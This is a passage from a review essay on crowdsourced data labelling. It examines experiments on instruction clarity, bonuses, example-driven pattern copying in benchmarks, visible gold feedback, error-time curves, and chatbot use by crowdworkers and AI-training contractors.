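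The bonus had a statistically significant effect on accuracy only among workers with rules, but the implied gain is about two points in all three groups, so the difference in significance is weak evidence that money helps only people who know what to look for. The timings are better evidence, because the bonus made workers slower if they had rules or incomplete rules, but not if they had the standard. A careful worker can check a ramp for a handrail a second time, but there is less to check in the phrase "accessible without help".

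Slowing down was only modestly useful. Doubling the time spent went with a gain in accuracy of about 2.6 percentage points. The paper reports a gain of 3.8 points for every 1% more time, but that misreads the coefficient, because the model uses the logarithm of time.

Rules helped mostly on entrances with barriers, where workers with the standard labelled 60% correctly and workers with rules labelled 76% correctly. On barrier-free entrances, accuracy was already 86% for workers with the standard and no bonus, and 95% for those with rules and the bonus. Workers without rules called many inaccessible entrances accessible, and a model trained on their labels could learn to overlook the same barriers. For a wheelchair user planning a trip, that mistake is more harmful than labelling an accessible entrance inaccessible.

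Workers with rules also found the task easier. On average they reported trouble with 14 images, compared with 18 for workers given the standard, and 56% said the guidelines had helped a lot, compared with 43%. In the paper's statistical model, rules added about 10 points of accuracy, 3.7 times as much as a university education and 6.3 times as much as previous experience.

The main weakness of the experiment is its answer key. One of the researchers labelled the photographs using the full rules, so workers with rules could see the key's criteria while everyone else had to guess them. For example, a worker with the standard might reasonably judge that a wheelchair user could get up a gentle ramp alone even though it had no handrail. The researchers would mark that answer wrong because the rules require a handrail, and some workers could lose the £3 bonus as a result.

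Laux and colleagues reply that workers with rules still made mistakes, that differing interpretations are undesirable in accessibility, and that they took their rules from German building codes. These are fair points, but the experiment shows only that workers reproduce a requester's definition much better when the requester tells them what it is, which is often what a requester needs. Testing whether rules also make workers better judges of accessibility would require an answer key made by wheelchair users who had tried the entrances.

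### What the rules and the bonus cost

Accuracy has to be weighed against time. Workers with rules took 2.95 seconds per image on average, against 2.56 seconds under the standard. The best group, with rules and a bonus, took 3.4 seconds. The paper reports this as 32% longer than the fastest group, but the true gap must be somewhat larger, because workers without a bonus averaged 2.47 seconds across all three sets of guidelines and the fastest group can't have been slower than that.

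The same averages imply that workers who had rules but no bonus took only about 2.5 seconds per image, again assuming groups of similar size. If so, the rules by themselves added almost no time, and the slowdown came from workers checking the rules more carefully when they could earn a bonus.

Laux and colleagues work through an example in which a requester needs 1,000 images labelled and pays $5 an hour, or $7.50 with the bonus. The last column below uses the experiment's accuracy figures.

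| Guidelines and pay | Seconds per image | Cost of 1,000 images | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.5 | $3.47 | 749 |
| Rules | 2.9 | $4.03 | 856 |
| Rules and bonus | 3.4 | $7.08 | 867 |

Switching from the standard to rules adds 107 correct labels for 56 cents, or about half a cent each. Adding the bonus produces another 11 for $3.05, or about 28 cents each. The middle row includes some workers who had the bonus, so the table understates what the bonus adds, perhaps by half. Even so, each extra correct label would cost more than 20 times as much through the bonus as through the rules.

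The example also understates the cost of the bonus by treating it as a 50% rise in hourly pay. In the experiment, workers could earn a £3 bonus for labelling 100 images, which took less than five minutes on average. At that rate, a requester with 1,000 images could owe up to £30 in bonuses. A much smaller bonus might work as well, and Laux and colleagues suggest testing this.

The table doesn't include the cost of writing the rules, which could determine whether they are worth writing for a small job. If an expert charges $500 to draft and check them, that adds half a cent per image for 100,000 images, slightly more than the labelling itself costs. For 1,000 images it adds 50 cents per image, and the requester might do better to label them personally.

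In the peer-reviewed commentary *Better pay, clearer guidance*, Laux et al. (2025) argue that AI developers have an economic incentive to invest in both clearer instructions and higher pay. The experiment supports the argument for clearer instructions much more strongly than the one for higher pay, because the bonus was an expensive way to improve accuracy. There are other good reasons to pay annotators more.

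### Longer text and added pictures

Rädsch and colleagues found no gain from longer written instructions when they tested a harder task, tracing the outline of every surgical instrument in images from keyhole surgery. The team chose 234 images, many of them difficult because the instruments crossed, were blurred or lay in shadow. Each of five suppliers labelled every image four times under each of three sets of instructions, producing 14,040 labelled images in total. Four suppliers were annotation companies, with 156 professional annotators between them, and the fifth was a group of 708 workers on Mechanical Turk.

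The minimal instructions had 168 words on seven slides. They defined a medical instrument as a long, rigid object that someone places inside the patient and handles from outside, and listed a few examples. The extended text had 446 words on ten slides. It added counterexamples such as bandages and needles, more detail on how to treat holes in an instrument, and unusual cases such as writing on top of the image. The third version had 961 words on 16 slides and illustrated these points with marked-up surgical images.

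To score an outline, the researchers compared it with an expert reference using the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times \text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside the annotator's outline} + \text{area inside the reference outline}}$$

A perfect outline scores 1 and an outline that misses the instrument completely scores 0. Rädsch and colleagues called a score of 0 a severe error. It usually means the annotator overlooked an instrument or outlined something that wasn't one.

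The extended text had no statistically significant effect on severe errors or outline quality. For the typical supplier, severe errors rose by 0.4%. These results contradicted the professional annotators, who had said in the team's survey that fuller text improves understanding.

With pictures, severe errors fell at all five suppliers, by 14% to 52% compared with the extended text. Compared with the minimal text, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times as high (95% range 0.28 to 0.50). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the error rate fell by less than the odds did. An annotator who made severe errors on 40% of images with the minimal text would make them on about 20% with pictures.

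The improvement came mainly on difficult images. The example pictures seem to have helped annotators decide what to outline, but they did not significantly improve the outlines once annotators had found an instrument.

All the suppliers received the three versions in the same order, from least to most detailed, with new annotators for each round and at least ten days between rounds. This order kept the detailed instructions from influencing the earlier rounds, but a company could have improved with practice. Practice probably doesn't explain the result, because the second round went no better than the first.

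Professionals did much better than crowdworkers throughout. With the minimal text, the median company made 307 severe errors and the Mechanical Turk workers made 549. After adjustment for the other factors, a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times a crowdworker's. The pictures reduced severe errors by a median of 34% at the companies but by only 14% on Mechanical Turk, although the crowdworkers' median Dice score rose by 20%.

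These comparisons mix several differences. The professionals worked full-time in company offices and labelled 72 images each, while the crowdworkers labelled only four each and so had little chance to get used to the task. The two groups also used different drawing software. Each crowdworker needed at least 5,000 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate, so they were not a careless sample by the platform's own measure.

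### Why extra words helped in one experiment and not the other

When Laux and colleagues replaced instructions of about 15 words with instructions of about 70, accuracy rose by 10.7 points. Rädsch and colleagues found no measurable effect from replacing 168 words with 446. The results probably differ because of what the extra words allowed the workers to do.

The rules for entrances included decisions that workers could not have guessed, such as treating a ramp without a handrail as a barrier. They were written in terms of steps, curbs and handrails, which everybody recognises, and the new facts could determine the labels for many of the photographs. The incomplete rules had the same format as the full ones and twice as many words as the standard, but left out the handrail and the 2 cm limit. They improved accuracy by only about two points, so format and length contributed little.

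In the surgical task, some of the added text covered rare cases. Much of the rest used words that mean little to somebody who has never been in an operating theatre. For example, the extended text included an instruction not to outline coagulation sponges, which annotators can't follow if they don't know what one looks like. The picture version repeated the definition and showed images of a bandage, a needle and a metal clip crossed out in red, which gave annotators the knowledge they needed to apply a rule they already had.

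The picture version was also more than twice as long as the extended text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. Many of the additional words were captions or definitions repeated from one slide to the next, so they are unlikely to explain the difference by themselves. Testing the pictures with only the minimal text would separate the effect of the pictures from that of the added text, and might produce instructions that people are more willing to read.

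Workers on the entrance task also saw the guidelines beside each photograph, where they were hard to miss, whereas the surgical annotators had to go through a set of slides. Some of the surgical annotators may have skimmed this longer text, as Rothwell's workers did, but nobody measured how much of it they read.

This suggests a practical test, though neither experiment tried it directly. Before adding a sentence, the requester can look for an item that a worker would label differently after reading it. In the instructions for the invented bus company, "Read carefully" fails this test. "If you cannot tell whether the problem is over, choose Urgent" passes, because it changes the label of every message that leaves this unclear. Even true, well-written sentences that fail the test make the useful ones harder to find and, as Wu and Quinn suspect, may put workers off starting.

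### Better instructions or a second check

Requesters often rely on checking to catch errors that instructions don't prevent. At annotation companies, an experienced worker usually reviews each label and corrects it before delivery. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, measured the effect of these checks by comparing the companies' labels from before and after checking. The study used surgical images from the same collection, the same three sets of instructions and 34 checkers. It covered 57,648 labelled images, including those from Mechanical Turk.

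The checks improved the labels very little, and far less than better instructions with pictures did. With the minimal text, they made no substantial improvement. With either of the longer versions, the median Dice score didn't change at two of the companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. The checkers removed some severe errors, but the great majority remained.

One likely reason the checks added little is that the checkers worked from the same instructions as the annotators. A checker who also thinks a metal clip counts as an instrument will approve an annotator's outline of a clip. That can't be the whole explanation, because the checks added little even when the instructions had pictures. Checkers also decide for themselves how much to change, and the share of images they modified varied greatly between companies.

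The study also helps to explain why crowdworkers gained less from the pictures. Rädsch and colleagues classified about 20% of the Mechanical Turk images as spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted just to get paid, but none of the images from the companies. Better instructions don't help workers who have no intention of following them. An engineer identified the spam by looking at every image, with the time taken as supporting evidence, so a few honest but confused workers may have been counted as spammers.

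The companies also charged less, even though they employ full-time staff and checkers. Their prices were between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same images cost on Mechanical Turk, and the median saving was 61.1%. Wages may be part of the explanation, since the companies' annotators worked in low-cost countries and the researchers set the Mechanical Turk payments to be fair.

### What examples cost

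Pictures and worked examples can also narrow the data, especially when the annotator has to write something. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for language models). The benchmarks' creators had hired crowdworkers to write the questions and had shown them examples, usually fewer than ten. For each benchmark, Parmar and colleagues found the most common word pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions.

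On average, 72.7% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one pattern. Workers reproduced it in 59% of the training questions and 62% of the test questions.

| Benchmark and subject | Pattern in the examples | Share of examples | Share of training questions | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, how long events last | "How long did/was…" | 100% | No training set | 88% |
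| DROP, reasoning with numbers | "How many yards/points/years…" | 70% | 63% | 63% |
| Quoref, working out who or what a text refers to | "What is the name…" | 36% | 57% | 60% |
| ROPES, reasoning about a described situation | "Which is/would…" | 43% | 74% | 21% |

In Quoref, the pattern was even more common in the workers' responses than in the examples. Five benchmarks showed this amplification, and they had relatively many examples, so adding more of the same sort would not solve the problem.

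These figures alone don't prove that the workers were copying, because several of the patterns are common ways to begin an English question, such as "What is" or "What did". Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with or without examples in the instructions. When the students had examples, 68% of their questions for the task about durations followed the "how long" pattern, compared with 38% when they didn't. For the Quoref task, 32% of the questions asked for a name when the students had examples and 8% when they didn't. The students also used about twice as many different patterns without examples.

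There were only ten students, and they were not crowdworkers, but the direction of the effect is still clear for both tasks. The 38% shows that some of the repetition comes from the subject, since there are only so many natural ways to ask about a duration.

To see how this affects models, the researchers trained some only on questions that followed the pattern and tested them on both kinds. In DROP, the model scored 75.7 out of 100 on questions that followed the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. A model trained on all of the questions scored 78.9 on the rest, so the first model did badly on them because its training questions were too much alike, not because the other questions were harder.

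In practice, developers train on the whole set, which reduces the damage. Parmar and colleagues tested two sizes of the T5 model on six of the benchmarks. On questions that broke the pattern, the smaller model scored about 10% lower on average, and the larger one less than 3% lower. Both sizes of another model, BART, scored about 10% lower. A benchmark full of copied patterns can therefore make a model look better than it is, because most of the test questions resemble the ones it trained on.

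All of these models are tiny by current standards. The larger T5 has 770 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Today's models learn from so much other text that repetitive training questions probably limit them less. Repetitive test questions are still a problem, however capable the model is, because a benchmark mostly about yards and touchdowns is a poor measure of general numerical reasoning.

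The risk depends on what the annotator produces. Someone who chooses between "barrier-free" and "not barrier-free" has no wording to copy, although a few similar examples might give them a narrow idea of what a barrier looks like. Contractors who write prompts for chatbots do work much more like the question writers', and a requester who shows them five sample prompts about travel planning will probably get many more on the same topic. Parmar and colleagues recommend varying the examples and checking for repeated patterns during collection. They also suggest giving each writer a different random sample from a growing pool of earlier contributions, so that no single pattern reaches everyone.

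## How much effort workers spend

A worker can give a wrong label because they misunderstood the task, lacked the skill for it, or didn't try. Suppose a passenger writes to the invented bus company: "back doors on the 42 still flapping about lol, nearly lost my bag". The correct label is "Urgent". One worker thinks "urgent" means angry, sees a cheerful message and chooses "Not urgent". Another doesn't know enough English to understand "flapping about" and guesses "Not urgent". A third chooses "Not urgent" for every message without reading any.

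Three workers may give the same bad label for different reasons, so the requester can't tell from the labels whether to add a definition, translate the instructions or pay a bonus. In principle, the requester could find the cause by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the labels improve. But clearer instructions may also make people try harder, so better labels after a rewrite don't prove that workers had misunderstood the old version.

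### Why requesters suspect laziness

When results are bad, requesters often assume that the worker didn't try. *Prototype Tasks* (Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons. People tend to blame a bad result on whoever produced it and overlook the circumstances (the fundamental attribution error). Experts also underestimate how hard their task is for a newcomer. For example, *Distributional Ground Truth* (2020) asked workers to label the parts of user interfaces and budgeted five minutes per task, but workers took 635 seconds on average, more than twice as long.

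Misunderstanding can also look like laziness in the data. A worker who thinks "urgent" means angry can skim for capitals and exclamation marks, and will finish sooner than one who works out whether a danger is over. A requester who rejects the fastest workers may therefore reject someone who honestly misunderstood the instructions.

*A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) classified 30% of the language-research tasks it examined on Mechanical Turk as having incomplete instructions that could lead some workers to interpret the task differently from the requester.

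Gaikwad and colleagues tested how much requesters are to blame for poor work. Seven experienced requesters each designed three tasks, got comments from a few workers who tried them, and revised the designs. The team then randomly assigned new workers to the original or the revised version. The requesters compared the results without knowing which version each came from, and preferred those from the revised version in 51 of 82 comparisons (62%). Random assignment made the two groups of workers alike, so the original designs must have caused some of the poor work.

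The effect may be smaller for ordinary tasks, because the team chose tasks that were easy to misread or had difficult edge cases. The statistical test treated the 82 judgments as independent, although they came from only seven people. The experiment also measured only the quality of the results, so workers may have understood the revised tasks better, tried harder, or both.

### What the usual measures miss

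Requesters can't observe effort directly, so they infer it from signs such as time spent, which is the easiest to record but also easy to fake. In *Distributional Ground Truth*, workers who spent longer tended to label more precisely, with a correlation of 0.449, so time accounted for about a fifth of the variation in precision. But 22 workers who labelled nothing logged a combined 188,416 seconds (more than 52 hours). The paper suggests that some workers had learned that requesters check the time and were manipulating it.

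Even the time workers actually spend on a task is an ambiguous measure of effort. A worker may be slow because they are checking carefully or because the instructions are confusing. In Laux and colleagues' experiment, a bonus slowed down only the workers whose guidelines gave them something specific to check.

The amount of work someone completes measures persistence, which can come at the expense of care. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), an experiment on whether a task's purpose motivates people, workers marked the centres of cells in images. Their accuracy was 1.8% lower once they had labelled between six and ten images, and 14% lower once they had labelled more than ten. A requester who judged effort by output would have given the highest rankings to workers whose accuracy was falling.

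Software can also count clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. These counts can show that a worker never touched the page, but they don't measure thinking. Someone who studies a photograph for a minute and then clicks once produces the same counts as someone who spends that minute looking at their phone before clicking. The counts also depend on the interface, because typing tags records more activity than clicking buttons.

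When an AI system proposes labels and a person checks them, the requester can count how many the person changes. A high count may mean that the person is diligent, or that they are changing labels that were already right.

### Error-time curves

Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015) took a different approach. They controlled how long workers had and measured how their errors changed. The procedure has five steps:

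1. Choose items with known answers and about seven time limits, which might range from a fifth of a second to 20 seconds.
2. Give each worker items at every time limit, in random order. The software locks the answer when the time runs out.
3. Plot the share of wrong answers at each limit. In one of their examples, workers got 95% wrong with one second and 10% wrong with about 2.5 seconds.
4. Rescale the error rate to run from 1 to 0, and fit an S-shaped curve. Tasks need rescaling because someone guessing between two labels is wrong only half the time, while someone who has no time to type an answer is always wrong.
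5. Calculate the area under the curve.

If $e(t)$ is the rescaled error rate with a limit of $t$ seconds, the error-time area is:

$$\text{ETA} = \int_0^\infty e(t)\,dt$$

The area under the error-rate curve is measured in seconds. Suppose half of the workers need one second to judge a photograph and the other half need three. The error rate is 1 before one second, 0.5 from one to three seconds, and 0 after that. The area is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 seconds, which is the average time the workers needed.

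"Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves" estimates the effort a task takes by giving workers different time limits, plotting their error rate against the time allowed, and measuring the area under the curve. The limits remove much of the time that people spend on breaks or distractions. When workers had to find a spelling error in a sentence, they took 10.9 seconds without a limit, but 5.5 seconds was enough for 90% of them to get it right. Across ten common types of microtask, the area matched workers' own rankings of difficulty better than the other measures tested. A requester can estimate it with ten workers for less than $5 if each answer costs two cents.

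The method can also help a requester choose between designs. Workers took slightly longer to write their own tag for a picture (6.9 seconds) than to pick one from a list of 16 (6.4 seconds). But writing a tag had a slightly smaller area (3.08 seconds compared with 3.20), so it took slightly less effort by this measure.

The area measures how much effort a task demands, not how much a particular worker chooses to give. The rescaling can also hide misunderstanding. Someone who thinks "urgent" means angry will be wrong whether they have two seconds or 20 minutes. Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein acknowledge that a task people get wrong at every time limit can have a small area, because the measure tracks relative changes in performance.

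A requester comparing two sets of instructions should therefore also look at how many errors remain at the longest time limit. Instructions that save workers from puzzling over each item should let them reach the same error rate in less time, while instructions that correct a misreading should reduce the errors that remain at the longest limit. The 2015 experiments didn't test this, since they compared types of task and numbers of options rather than clear and unclear wording.

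### When one item needs many labels

Some items take much more effort than others within the same task. When workers label faces in photographs, for example, they can't tell how much work a photograph requires without searching it. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) studied this with 140 photographs, each containing between one and 14 faces. Mechanical Turk workers who had already qualified for this kind of work drew a box around each face.

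The researchers scored each face by dividing the area of overlap between the worker's box and the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero. The average score and recall (the share of faces that workers found) both fell as the number of faces rose.

Pay seems an obvious explanation. Workers got $0.16 for any photograph with one to seven faces, so each box earned 16 cents in the easiest photograph and about 2 cents in one with seven. But matching pay to the work didn't help, and neither did most of the other standard remedies:

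| Method | How it worked | Accuracy (out of 100) | Average recorded time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $0.16 for 1–7 faces, $0.44 for 8–14 | 73.7 | 183 |
| Variable pay | 4 cents per face, set in advance | 69.1 | 227 |
| Bonus afterwards | 4 cents up front, the rest depending on how many faces the worker labelled correctly | 59.5 | 243 |
| Smaller tasks, faces marked from the answer key | Up to three faces per task | 67.5 | 558 |
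| Smaller tasks, faces marked by other workers | Up to three faces per task | 71.7 | 614 |
| Successive workers | Each added up to three boxes or adjusted earlier ones | 55.6 | 164 |
| Visible gold | Feedback on some photographs with known answers | 75.5 | 168 |

Only visible gold was more accurate than the baseline. The smaller tasks with faces marked by other workers were not significantly different from it, and the other methods were significantly worse. Time would have been a poor guide to quality, because the smaller tasks took more than three times as long as the baseline without improving accuracy, while visible gold improved accuracy and took less time. The researchers suggest that the bonus failed because workers didn't want to do extra work without a guarantee of payment.

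Gold items usually test workers without their knowledge. With visible gold, the worker labels a photograph as usual and then learns that it was a test. The page shows the correct boxes next to the worker's own, along with the number of faces missed, the number of boxes that matched no face, and a score for each correct match. Workers saw one visible gold photograph for every four ordinary ones.

This feedback can motivate workers, but it also clarifies the task. Every worker in the experiment, including those in the baseline group, had instructions with three correctly labelled photographs. A worker might still be unsure whether to box a blurred face in the background, or whether the box should include the hair. Right after a mistake, seeing the correct answer next to their own settles the question. The feedback may also reveal a mistake in the answer key, which workers can't report if the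 gold items stay hidden.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from clarity. The researchers also warned workers that they could lose future tasks if their results were poor, and many workers, perhaps including some careless ones, left after a few photographs. An improved version reached 79.3, but it also added a running score, bonuses and extra tests for workers who did badly, and it blocked those who kept failing. The gain from basic visible gold was only 1.8 points, and the significance tests probably overstate how certain that gain is, because they compared individual submissions even though one worker could supply many of them.

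Workers' accuracy declined over time when they got all their feedback at the beginning, but held steady when the feedback continued. Someone who has learned where a box should end will probably still know it 50 photographs later, so the decline looks more like fading attention than lost understanding. To separate these explanations, researchers could show some workers the correct boxes without warnings or scores, and give others the warnings and scores without the correct boxes.

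### Correcting an AI's suggestions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested effort in a newer kind of work, checking labels that an AI system has proposed. The 2,784 US participants, recruited on Prolific, each looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether the AI had picked out the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves to control which ones were wrong.

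They randomly varied three things:

- Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of the usual £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted toward the results. Four of these had wrong suggestions and three had correct ones.

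Participants made fewer corrections when they had to enter a figure. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also changed fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% when they had to enter a figure and 66% when they didn't (p = 0.028), but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for other factors. Beck and colleagues say the extra work reduced engagement, but these results don't show that. Some participants probably accepted suggestions to avoid typing, but others may have looked up the figure in order to type it and found that the AI was right, which would suggest more effort.

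The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure, and neither did the first three suggestions. The researchers think participants may already have been doing their best, but acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect about 7.5 pence from it, less than 4% of the basic pay. The result is therefore weak evidence about bonuses that are larger or easier to win.

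Time spent was again a poor guide to accuracy. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they got right and on those they got wrong. The correlation between a person's total time and accuracy was below 0.04, although slower participants were somewhat more accurate in the statistical model. Attitudes to AI mattered more, and participants who had been more sceptical of it in a survey a week earlier caught more of the errors.

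How many errors participants caught also depended heavily on the kind of error. They were careful enough to catch 82% of misprints, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. For the same pay, the same people caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

By itself, this doesn't rule out low effort, since someone could compare the digits and skip the rules. A table from BlackBerry's report is stronger evidence against low effort. The figure suggested to participants was correct, but recognising this required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and 79% of participants rejected it. Accepting it would have been easiest, especially for those who had to type a replacement, so the result can be explained by misunderstanding or missing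 expertise but not by laziness.

### The missing test of clarity

There is no direct test of whether clearer instructions make workers try harder. Beck and colleagues gave everyone the same instructions and recommended that future research examine their clarity. Hettiachchi and colleagues combined clearer feedback with warnings. Wu and Quinn found no significant differences in the time workers spent on eight versions of a task, but with groups of 15 workers, they could easily have missed one.

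Laux and colleagues came closest to measuring how instructions affect effort, because they varied both the guidelines and the bonus and timed the workers. But the time workers take is not a clear measure of their effort. Clear instructions may add time by giving workers more to check, or save time because workers don't have to work out what the requester meant.

A better experiment would randomly give workers clear or vague instructions and include some items that require care but no knowledge of the rules, such as spotting swapped digits. If workers with vague instructions also missed more of the swapped digits, they were probably trying less hard. If they made more mistakes only on items that depended on the rules, they were probably trying just as hard but misunderstanding the task.

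### Handing the task to a chatbot

Chatbots make it harder to infer workers' effort from their results, because a worker can now submit good work that a chatbot produced. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen chatbot use. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each reported by 28 of the 44. Some researchers may have suspected honest workers, and others may have missed chatbot use. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which had no instruction against it.

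Workers' reports also suggest that chatbot use is common. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used chatbots for some of their survey answers. *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research* (Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher, 2024) found much higher use among workers on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific or Clickworker.

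Of the 44 researchers who had seen chatbot use, 31 had expected it and taken precautions, and about 21 of those 31 had used warnings. These figures don't prove that warnings fail, because they leave out researchers whose warnings prevented chatbot use.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested whether asking people not to use chatbots works. In July 2023, they had 720 Prolific workers summarise medical abstracts. They varied the request and also made chatbots less convenient for some workers, by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copying and pasting. Software that they had trained to recognise chatbot text then estimated the share of summaries that chatbots had written:

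| Request to the worker | No barrier | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect: use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct: do not use chatbots | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Averaged across the columns, the direct request lowered chatbot use by about six percentage points. The direct request and a barrier together cut use by nearly half. The indirect request made no significant difference, so a requester who wants to forbid chatbots should say so explicitly.

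Asking workers not to use chatbots may also make them hide that they do. Without a barrier, the direct request reduced the share of workers who admitted using a chatbot from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the software's estimate of chatbot use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%, though each group had only about 80 people. A requester who relied on workers' answers would have thought that the request had almost ended chatbot use.

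The ban also had a drawback. The published version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that workers who were directly asked not to use chatbots kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. The researchers suspect that these workers avoided copying phrases from the abstract in case it looked like chatbot use. Chatbot summaries kept more keywords than human ones, but they were also more alike, which is a problem for anyone studying how people differ.

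These results are more than three years old, and some of the barriers are now easy to get around because chatbots can read images and operate a browser. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) explicitly banned chatbots and used software that blocked known browser agents and flagged workers who copied text, but still concluded that no protocol can fully prevent chatbot use.

A blanket ban on chatbots can also make a task harder to understand. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that some people use chatbots innocently, for example to translate the instructions. Many of the CrowdFlower workers in Gadiraju and colleagues' survey relied on translators long before chatbots existed. A requester could let workers use chatbots to translate the instructions but not to generate answers.

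Companies that train chatbots have the same problem with their own contractors. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents that banned AI use and spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for breaking the ban. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. One contractor showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, and said they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Nothing in this account suggests the contractor had misunderstood the rule.

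The documents also told reviewers not to explain to contractors why they suspected AI use, since that would make it easier to hide. This is the opposite of visible gold. It may help catch cheats, but a contractor who was suspected only for writing fluently and working fast would not learn why.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose between chatbot responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Clearer instructions would not make the random choices more reliable, and could make it easier to pick the worst response on purpose by defining what a bad one looks like.

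## What workers are told about the purpose of the labels

The invented bus company's clear instructions ended by telling workers what their labels were for. Such a sentence takes almost no effort to add, and could motivate workers and help them decide cases that the rules don't cover. But knowing the purpose can also change workers' answers, which is one reason some requesters leave it out.

### Marking cells for cancer researchers

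Chandler and Kapelner tested purpose as a motive in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*. They hired 2,471 people on Mechanical Turk, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, to mark cells in medical images. The task looked like any other labelling job, and the workers did not know they were in an experiment. Each worker got one of three versions at random:

- **Purpose:** A video thanked the workers and explained that researchers had more medical images than they could label themselves. It called the objects "cancerous tumor cells".
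- **No purpose:** The video gave only the instructions and called the cells "objects of interest".
- **Discarded work:** Workers got the no-purpose instructions, plus a warning that the system would not record their labels.

Before earning anything, workers had to watch the three-minute video, which they could not fast-forward, and pass a quiz. They then clicked on the centre of each of the 90 cells in an image, which took about five minutes. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the second, and so on down to a minimum of 2 cents. After each image, they could stop or continue, usually for less money, so the number of images they labelled is a reasonable measure of their motivation.

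| Version | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | How meaningful workers found the task (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% | 4.37 |
| No purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% | 3.54 |
| Discarded work | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% | 3.44 |

More people started work when they were told the purpose of the labels, and they kept going for longer. In the researchers' statistical model, telling workers the purpose raised participation by 4.6 percentage points and the share of people who labelled five or more images by 8.5 points, both statistically significant gains. If dropouts count as zero, workers labelled an average of about 5.7 images when they were told the purpose and 4.7 when they weren't.

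Telling workers the purpose of the labels did not clearly make them more precise. The 2.5-point gap in the table shrinks to 0.7 in the model, which counts every image equally and so gives more weight to people who labelled many. Accuracy dropped sharply after the tenth image, so a requester who states a purpose to keep people working may also want to limit how many images each person labels.

The warning about discarded work lowered precision by 7.2 points but did not significantly change the share of people who labelled five or more images. Participation was 4 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

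Chandler and Kapelner expected purpose to matter less in India, where more workers depended on Mechanical Turk for their main income, but they found no significant difference between the countries. They also conclude that people will work for less money when a task has meaning, citing earnings of $1.34 an hour for workers who knew the purpose and $1.41 for those who didn't. This difference was not statistically significant, and some of it would result from the pay scale, which paid less per image as workers labeled more.

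### Why "no purpose" is not the same as "pointless"

About a quarter of the workers dropped out before finishing an image, so nobody knows how precise they would have been. This doesn't affect the figures for participation or for labeling five or more images, because Chandler and Kapelner included the dropouts in both. But it does affect the comparison of precision, because more people left some groups than others, and the workers who stayed may have differed between groups.

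The researchers presume that the people who left the discarded-work group would have done much worse than those who stayed. If so, the warning reduced precision by more than 7.2 points.

Dropouts could also hide a small gain in precision from telling workers the purpose, but probably not a large one. About 44 more workers in every 1,000 labelled at least one image when they knew the purpose, and these extra workers may have been less committed. But they would make up only about 5% of the workers who labelled anything. Even if they were 20 points less precise than everyone else, they would lower the group's average by only about one point.

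It is also unclear how many workers in the no-purpose group guessed the purpose. One assumed that the "objects" were cells and found that quite interesting. Another suggested that the researchers use Mechanical Turk for similar work in pathology, to free medical staff for harder jobs. If many did guess, the experiment understates the effect of stating the purpose.

Besides having no purpose for their work, workers in the discarded-work group knew that nobody would check it, because the system wouldn't record their clicks. They could click carelessly without risking a rejection, which could by itself explain the fall in precision. The ratings fit this explanation, because this group did not find the task significantly less meaningful than workers who were given no purpose did. However, only people who finished gave ratings, and those who found the task pointless may already have left. The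 warning also came with an invitation to leave, which probably accounts for some of the lower participation.

A requester who says nothing about the labels' purpose should therefore not expect the drop in precision that the warning produced. More likely, fewer workers will start the task, and more of those who do will stop early.

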